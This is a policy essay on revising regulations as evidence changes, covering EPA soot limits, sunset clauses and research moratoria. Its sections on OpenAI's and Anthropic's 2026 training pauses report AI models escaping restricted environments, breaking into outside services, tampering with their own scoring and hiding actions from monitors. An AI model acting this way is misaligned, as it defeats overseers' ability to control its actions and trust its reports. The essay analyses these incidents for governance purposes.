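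The EPA has never completed a scheduled particle review within five years of its previous decision. The only decision to come sooner, in 2024, was an optional revision. Nothing happens automatically when the agency misses a deadline, so someone has to sue. The American Lung Association sued in the 1990s to obtain the review that led to the 1997 limit. Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter (PM2.5)* gave October 2011 as the date for the decision following the one in 2006, but the EPA published that decision in January 2013, partly because of a court order. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for the science to advance. That may be right, but a longer interval would help only if the agency kept to it.

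The duty to explain a departure from the committee's advice has been more effective. According to Tehran Times' *Scientists question U.S. air pollution decision*, 20 of the EPA's 22 scientific advisers on particles wanted a stricter annual limit in 2006, but the agency kept it at 15. An appeals court sent that decision back in 2009 because the EPA had not justified it adequately. The old limit stayed in place for six years after the 2006 decision, until the agency lowered it to 12.

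### The dispute over the 2024 limit

The EPA adopted the limit of 9 after one change of government, and another has since put it at risk. In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA completed a scheduled review and kept the limit at 12. It had dissolved its panel of particle specialists in 2018, and most of the remaining committee opposed a change. The agency's own staff had concluded that the evidence called the limit into question, according to EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024).

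When President Biden took office, the EPA dismissed the committee and appointed a new one. Two of the dismissed members returned, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The agency updated its scientific summary with recent studies, and all members of the new committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended a limit between 8 and 10, while the others preferred 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9. It estimated that the change would save about 4,500 lives a year and bring $77 in health benefits per dollar of cost, according to The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026).

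The staff of Trump's own EPA made their finding in 2020, before the change of government and before the newer studies were added. The evidence therefore supported some tightening whoever was in office, and the case for it did not depend on each president appointing scientists who agreed with him. How far to tighten was more of a judgement, because the law does not define an adequate margin of safety.

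In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the whole committee and left the seats empty for more than 13 months. The EPA said it was reversing the politicisation of the committee under Biden. The seven members it named in March 2026 include employees of a steelmaker and a carbon black producer, a retina specialist and two state officials, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026). The agency says the state officials give a stronger voice to those who have to apply the limits. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, note that none of the members is an academic researcher, although academics usually fill most of the seats. Some of the dismissed advisers have formed an independent group to do the same work, but the EPA has no legal duty to respond to it.

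The administration also tried to remove the limit without a new review. Industry groups and Republican-led states had already challenged it in court. The EPA first told the judges that it intended to write a replacement rule, which would have required it to publish its reasons and take comments. In November 2025 it instead asked them to strike down the limit, arguing that Biden's EPA should have reviewed all the evidence on particles and not just the recent studies. The court refused in June 2026. The law requires a thorough review every five years but also lets the agency revise a limit earlier, and the judges held that requiring a full review for every revision would stop it from responding promptly to new science (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

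Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. Shapiro and Burrus support them in *Amicus Brief*, arguing that much of the country cannot meet the limit because wildfires produce 44 per cent of the particles. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns how much a state can reasonably do about its air, not how much pollution is safe to breathe. Congress could change the law to combine the two questions, but if an agency combined them without saying so, it would be harder to see what scientists had found.

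The limit has so far had less effect than one might expect from the ruling, because states do not have to prepare clean-up plans until the EPA lists their areas as exceeding it. The EPA was supposed to decide by February 2026 which areas those are, but it missed that deadline too. A federal judge ruled in July that the agency had broken the law, and it now has until early 2027 (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*).

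The legal duties to give reasons and follow a procedure kept the limit in place when the government wanted to remove it. The deadlines and the committee gave much less protection, because the EPA could miss the deadlines until someone sued and could replace the scientists who were meant to check its work. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's commentary, asks whether judges will keep giving the committee's advice so much weight if every administration appoints a new committee. Fixed, overlapping terms would help by preventing any single administration from replacing all the members at once. The June ruling may also help the present EPA because, according to a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026), the agency can now reopen the limit without a full review.

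Other planned reviews have had similar problems. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and scheduled a review halfway through. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the EPA decided to keep its standards for the later years. In April 2018, under Trump, it decided that they were too strict. Fuel had become cheaper than expected since 2012, which was a legitimate reason to reconsider the standards, but the election did more than fuel prices to change the EPA's conclusion.

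### Whether sunset clauses end anything

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Granger Morgan, an engineer who studies public policy, gave the conference the more practical modern argument that expiry dates force people to reconsider rules made with gaps in their knowledge. He added that the research needed to fill those gaps is often the weaker part of such arrangements.

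Legislatures often renew a temporary law until it becomes permanent. Britain passed emergency powers against terrorism in 1974, in an act with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them for a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law in 2000. The US Congress introduced a tax credit for research in 1981, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiry dates in the tax code suit politicians, because companies that depend on a tax break have to lobby for it again every few years.

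The record of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, is more mixed. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two. One of those two was the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice the public learned about only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics leverage, but earlier deadlines had passed without such a change because most people did not know what the government was doing.

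The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in September 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewal, without showing that the ban had failed. If the law had had no sunset clause, they would have needed a majority in both chambers to repeal it. A sunset clause therefore shifts power to those who would gain if the law lapsed, and they may have no better evidence than the law's supporters.

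Expiry clauses that come with a proper review seem to achieve more. Texas has reviewed most of its state agencies about every 12 years since the late 1970s. A standing commission with its own staff studies each agency before its expiry date and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. The legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. Most agencies survive, often with changes to how they work. Prompting these changes is probably a better use of an expiry date than closing agencies, since the threat of abolition makes an agency cooperate with the review even when nobody expects it to close. Reviews also take time and money, and several of the states that adopted sunset laws in the 1970s later abandoned them.

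### The ban on supersonic flight

Rules without a review or expiry date can long outlast the conditions that led to them. Morgan's example was a rule requiring extra metal in cast parts, which regulators introduced when nobody could be sure of the parts' strength. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. A better-known case is the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

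In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed several times a day for about six months to find out whether people would tolerate sonic booms. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. This was reasonable because every supersonic aircraft of the time produced a loud boom. But the rule limited speed instead of noise, so it would have applied to a quiet supersonic aircraft as well as to Concorde.

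Aircraft designers later found ways to reduce the boom. In 2003, flight tests of a modified fighter jet showed that changing an aircraft's shape could soften the shock wave that reaches the ground. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider every two years, from the end of 2020, whether it could amend the ban, but the rule still did not change. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. The aircraft flew at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to develop limits based on noise.

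The order came 52 years after the ban and 22 years after the test of the modified fighter. Evidence supported it, but its timing probably depended at least as much on a company with an aircraft to sell and a president who wanted to remove regulations. For most of that period no company had a strong reason to demand a change, and passengers did not know that they might have had faster flights. The ban may also have discouraged the research that would have justified lifting it, because few manufacturers would design a quiet aircraft that could not fly over their largest market.

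It is hard to tell how much harm the ban did. Concorde burned a lot of fuel and never sold widely, so supersonic travel over land might have failed commercially anyway. A noise limit would have let manufacturers find out whether it could succeed, while giving people on the ground the same protection.

### Review clauses in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, includes several ways to revise it. Each year the European Commission must consider whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as AI systems that screen job applicants. It must evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can also change some details without a new law, including the high-risk list and the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The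 European Parliament or the member states' governments can block such a change. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object.

The first major revision came from outside these reviews. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses were due to apply. The amendments postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

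None of these duties had yet applied, so nobody could have learned from experience whether they worked. The official reason was that Europe was not ready. The bodies writing the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, had missed their April 2025 deadline, and several countries had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the law. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms had also asked for a two-year pause, and the American government had criticised EU technology rules for months. Civil society groups objected that the amendments would weaken people's protection.

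The standards were not ready, and a company cannot follow a standard that does not exist. That was a good reason to change the timetable, but it was not evidence about whether the duties themselves are too strict or too weak. The postponement was mostly what the 2010 survey calls changing without learning. It also penalised companies that had prepared on time and gave them a reason to wait before preparing for the next deadline.

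Much stronger evidence supports another change in the same amendments. Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. Lawmakers added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The harm was visible, and the law changed within months. Campaigners lobbied for this ban too, so we can't tell whether a revision is a correction just by checking whether anyone lobbied for it. A better test is whether the people making the change can name something they have learned about the technology or the rule since the original decision, and whether it supports that particular change.

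The delay will also leave less evidence for the scheduled review. If the full evaluation is still due in August 2029, the Commission will have about 20 months of experience with the main high-risk duties, rather than the three years originally planned, and 12 months with those for products, rather than two years.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the state's frontier AI law covers. From the same date, the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the safety incidents that developers report. Together these duties come close to planned adaptation, since California will collect new evidence and consider it on a schedule. But the legislature does not have to respond to the department's recommendations, so the law could stay the same even if the evidence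 supports changing it. A duty to accept each recommendation or publish reasons for refusing it, like the one that helped the court in the particle case, would make the recommendations harder to ignore.

Utah's 2024 law requiring companies to disclose some uses of AI was due to expire in May 2025. The legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty, so the deadline prompted a review, though after only a year of experience with the law. Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, failed to agree on amendments the next year and, in August 2025, postponed the start from February to June 2026. As in Europe, legislators reconsidered the law before they could see how it worked in practice.

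### Explicitly temporary commitments

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes making important commitments about advanced AI explicitly temporary. New institutions, laws or agreements would end on a set date unless people chose to renew them. He worries about lock-in on a very large scale. If governments write the basic rules for a world with superintelligence while they understand little about it, those rules could last much longer than anyone intended, and AI systems could help enforce them.

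An expiry date might also make it easier to reach a decision. A government that would never accept a permanent limit on its AI industry might accept one for five years, and a company can plan around a restriction if it knows when the restriction will end. But Madison's reply to Jefferson still applies. He warned that if all laws lapsed at set times, people could not rely on contracts or property, and a country that failed to agree on replacements in time might be left without a government. The weapons ban shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since a minority that prefers no rule can wait for the rule to expire.

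Temporary commitments also favour whoever is stronger when they end. An agreement to share resources, like the one Forethought describes between the United States and China, could lapse just when the country that had fallen behind needed it. For commitments that protect a weaker party, regular reviews that make cancellation difficult would be safer than automatic expiry.

For other commitments, much depends on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a government limits the training of the most powerful AI models for five years because it does not know whether companies can control them. If the limit expires automatically, developers have little reason to help answer that question and a strong incentive to delay the renewal vote. If the limit stays until an independent body has reported on the evidence and the legislature has voted on its report, developers will want the research finished, because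 they cannot train those models without it.

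## Temporary halts while evidence is gathered

When people think a technology is too risky to continue with but know too little to write a lasting rule for it, they can halt the work temporarily and use the time to learn. It must be clear which work has to stop, and someone must be able to enforce the halt. Research into the danger has to continue. There also has to be a test for when to lift the halt, because without one it may last for years or end when people lose patience.

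### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the resulting "recombinant DNA". Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique simple enough for many laboratories to use.

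In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce the request, but scientists generally complied. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of those relied on the same small circle of funders, journals and colleagues.

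About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research with NIH money, but few biologists could afford to lose a grant. When a team in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, the team destroyed the clones and repeated the work.

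In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA researchers put into it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

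The moratorium lasted about seven months and produced little of this evidence. Most of it came later, under rules that let the safer experiments go ahead and that the NIH could loosen one category at a time. The halt was useful mainly because it gave scientists time to write those rules before the technique spread widely. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it as an overreaction. He was right to question the size of the danger, but nobody had measured it in 1974, and delaying part of one field by a few months was a small loss.

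Other critics objected to who had made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons. The organisers argued that a group with three and a half days to reach agreement had to keep to questions it could answer. That is a reasonable defence for one meeting, but no later meeting with the same authority took up the questions left out.

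In Cambridge, Massachusetts, people outside the field took part in the decision. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents, none of them specialists in the technique, heard evidence from both sides. The board recommended letting the work continue with some safeguards beyond those the NIH required, and the council agreed.

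### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Biologists call experiments that give an organism new abilities "gain of function." The controversial experiments make a virus more harmful or more contagious, often to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

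In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a laboratory on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The government could enforce the funding halt because it controlled the money, but this gave it no power over privately funded or foreign laboratories.

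Agencies could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten resume, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to mice to test treatments, work that few people had meant to prevent. Exemptions allowed agencies to narrow a pause that was too broad without ending it.

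During the pause, the government commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. In a report of more than a thousand pages, the firm could compare one experiment with another, but there were few data on how often laboratory staff make mistakes, so nobody could say with confidence how likely an accident was. The pause ended in December 2017 because the Department of Health and Human Services had set up a panel to review such projects before they were funded, although the main uncertainty about the risk remained. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years and did not publish its members' names, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether it worked.

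In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a stricter policy that covered more pathogens and was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it did, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready. The NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. As in 2014, the halt was to end when officials finished a document, but this time the order did not commission a study like Gryphon's. As such a halt goes on, it increasingly has the effect of a ban, even though nobody has had to justify banning the research.

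### OpenAI's pauses

AI companies halted parts of their work several times in 2026. Most of these halts involved reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error stage of training. Each company decided for itself, and most of the details come from the companies' own statements.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
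| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Training of future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days by its own count, until 1 October | Repairs, after agents had tested the defences |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported | – |
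| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL training tasks | About a month | A rebuilt system for checking the tasks |
| Anthropic, summer | Tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | Over by 31 August | Better isolation and live monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier RL training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automatic monitor |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining, the first main stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's judgement that it is ready |

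OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models also broke into four other services during the attack. The company first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided separately when each type of work could resume. Smaller training runs continued so that staff could study how models behaved and test the safeguards. This met the need for research during a halt, but OpenAI's condition for restarting the largest run, "more evidence of alignment", was vague.

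OpenAI now monitors every RL training run and evaluation in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff receive an alert about a serious breach and cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. Making stopping the default addresses a failure in May and June, when employees noticed warning signs but let the tests continue.

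The evidence about the models themselves was thinner. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a simulation based on the test that had led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the simulation itself, and the large run was going to train Astra's successors, not Astra. Four weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of one successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. Astra's good behaviour was therefore a poor guide to its successor's. Shelving the release kept the model from the public, a narrower step than halting its development.

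By then OpenAI had paused again, this time with a much clearer condition for resuming than in August. On 20 September an agent in training, meant to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run permanently. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further.

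OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to pause to 25 September, so most of the paused work may have stopped for only about six days.

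OpenAI used the halt to set teams of agents to work on escaping from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, got out of their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the halt also made other people's software safer. But OpenAI decided for itself that its condition had been met. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

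### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pauses began after it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests run by an outside company. It told Axios that it had needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which models work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers must now check that a model cannot escape from the test environment and that each task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way round it. By the end of August the outside and internal hacking tests were running again and most RL training had resumed, although some of the riskier tasks were still waiting for human review or an updated monitor.

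Anthropic may have learned more from the earlier freeze in April. It was creating RL tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. For about a month it allowed no changes to the tasks while staff rebuilt the review system. They found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and returned those to training only after fixing them.

An experiment suggests why this mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew models could cheat on, then put it through simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The simulations do not show how the model would act in a real system, but the comparison isolates one cause of misbehaviour that developers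 can address. Anthropic did not find every problem during the freeze, and it later acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that behind the July incidents.

In November Anthropic announced a halt that no incident had prompted. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic also mentioned one in the prospectus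 for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the prospectus can only help confirm that Anthropic waited. To judge whether the wait achieved anything, outsiders would need to see the standard for resuming and the evidence that the company had met it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to make them safe. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic does not commit to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

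Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning about what would happen if one developer paused by itself. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security standards without help from governments.

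The obvious reply is that the promise was supposed to hold even when keeping it was hard. The leading developers are usually close together, so a pledge that depends on having a large lead will seldom apply, and it lapses when competition gives a company the strongest reason to take fewer precautions. Tech Trenches makes a similar objection to Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if every rival did the same. It expects at least one rival to refuse, so the offer would never take effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also argues that by competing at the front, Anthropic encourages others to go faster as well as to be more careful.

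A promise by Anthropic could limit the risk from its own models, which the incidents in July showed was not negligible, though Anthropic was right that one company's promise cannot limit the risk from everybody else. The argument from competition is also weaker after the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work without waiting for all their rivals to agree to stop. But those halts were short and partial, and Anthropic released new models in both September and November. The halts are therefore weak evidence of whether either company would accept a pause of a year.

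### Whether one developer should stop alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the case for slowing down depends on what people could do with the time. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or act independently well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about them from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

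The halts of 2026 support the first part of this. Within weeks, staff found faulty training tasks, gaps in network controls and ways for agents to escape. These are specific problems that other people can check, and a company can probably look for them without losing much ground to its rivals. It is much harder to find out whether a more capable future model will accept human control. None of the halts came close to answering that question, and Amodei's year or two would be a very long time for one company to wait while others went ahead.

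In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei gives no reason for his confidence, or for thinking he would recognise when to stop. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. That would remove the concern about authoritarian states, so the answer would show whether Amodei's other two reasons are enough for him to oppose a pause.

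If American companies slowed down, the US might lose less ground to China than it seems. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up and had to rely more on their own research.

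Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to human extinction. They want an international halt on frontier AI until researchers have good reason to be confident that it can continue safely, which they say could take decades. Before that, they want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development when they decide to. People who reject the forecast of extinction can still accept the case for an off switch, since a government that might need a halt has to prepare for it beforehand. The biologists of the 1970s lifted their halt when the evidence changed, and a government would have to be ready to do the same.

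### Calls to pace the whole field

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

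Amodei's September essay called for evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. By November he was also proposing the main points of an American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the parts that would slow development:

- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
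- Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- A company whose model passed certain thresholds of capability could not continue training or deploying it without matching improvements in safety.

The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that developers would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each limit. Developers would also need an agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds human intelligence, which nobody has yet.

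David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that large developers can absorb the rules' fixed costs but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection, although a new company would still face the costs as it approached the frontier. Trump has said the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

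Unlike the company halts, Amodei's proposals would give an authority the power to make every American developer stop, and would have someone other than the developer decide when it may continue. They are weaker on scope because he gives no values for the thresholds. Mowshowitz doubts that audits and risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to evade them, and asks what would happen after a bad result. For the waiting period, that depends on the agency. If it has too few staff to finish its assessment in 90 days, or is reluctant to order an extension, the company can go ahead even if no one has learned whether it is safe to do so. If the model were kept out of such work until the agency published its findings, the company would have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

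## How political systems reverse a policy

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their 2026 halts whenever they judged themselves ready. Reversing a law is harder because it requires winning over everyone who can block the change. Political scientists and historians are generally better at explaining when reversals happen than whether they improve things.

### Repairable mistakes

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, wrote in *Democracy in America* that the Americans' great advantage was being able to "commit faults which they may afterward repair". He thought they made many bad laws, and that aristocracies legislated more skillfully because their rulers stayed in power long enough to carry out lasting plans. But American officials held power briefly, and an incompetent one shared no lasting interest with the next, so nobody was committed to continuing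 a mistake.

He said this holds only if the community can survive its bad laws until it corrects them. In an earlier chapter he warned that a democracy learns only from experience, and that many nations may perish while they wait for the consequences of their errors.

In *The Confidence Trap*, the British political theorist David Runciman (2013) draws a warning from this argument. He follows democracies through seven periods of crisis between 1918 and 2008. He argues that they notice trouble late and respond clumsily, but usually recover because they can drop a policy that fails. Citizens then conclude that their democracy will always recover. Chronicles quotes him as saying that democracies "build up long-term problems, comforted by the knowledge that they will adapt". According to the Institute for Government's *Big Thinkers*, he also thinks democracies stop adapting too soon, once the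 worst is over, and leave some of the causes in place.

Runciman's argument is difficult to test because he can attribute a well-handled crisis to a democracy's adaptability and a badly handled one to its complacency, a problem that a reviewer in The Conversation also complains about. His cases also come mostly from rich countries whose democracies survived, so it is hard to separate the effect of adaptable institutions from that of wealth or luck. His argument is most useful as a caution that a long record of recoveries is weak evidence about whether a democracy can recover from a new kind of mistake, particularly one that might not meet Tocqueville's condition.

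### Who can block a change

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy, such as a president, a second legislative chamber or a coalition partner.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government and an upper house must agree on how strictly to regulate a technology, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is strictest. The government prefers 3, the upper house prefers 7, and the present rule is at 5. Any change that pleases one displeases the other, so the rule stays. New evidence of harm then persuades both to want a rule 2 points stricter than they did before, so the government now prefers 5 and the upper house 9. The rule stays at 5 even though both have become stricter,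 because the government now prefers it to any alternative.

If the two had started closer together, at 4 and 6, the same evidence would have moved them to 6 and 8. Both would then have preferred any rule between 5 and 7 to the existing one. A single ruler who started at 5 would have changed the rule to 7, but she would have done the same if the evidence had been false, and nobody could have blocked the change.

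The vetoes that Collingridge wanted interest groups to have would therefore block corrections as well as mistakes. One answer is to require wider consent to adopt a policy on a new technology than to undo it, which is roughly how a sunset clause works. Madison's objection to expiring laws also applies, because people can't rely on a policy that a small group can end.

Tsebelis tested the theory on western European laws about working conditions in the 1980s and found that coalitions whose parties disagreed more passed fewer important laws. This finding supports his claim about stability, but a count of laws does not measure how many corrected an error.

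### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that policy often changes suddenly after decades of calm, a pattern that vetoes and the preferences of those in power don't fully explain. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they explained it by attention. Legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most to specialists, who usually favour the policy they run. Critics can break this arrangement by changing how the public sees the subject or by taking it to an institution the specialists don't control. Newcomers then join the argument, which attracts more attention and more newcomers.

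American nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s a small group of officials, companies and members of Congress promoted it as cheap and modern. Opponents later took their concerns to courts, licensing hearings and state regulators, and press coverage turned hostile. Congress broke up the agency and the joint committee that had run the programme. Utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1979.

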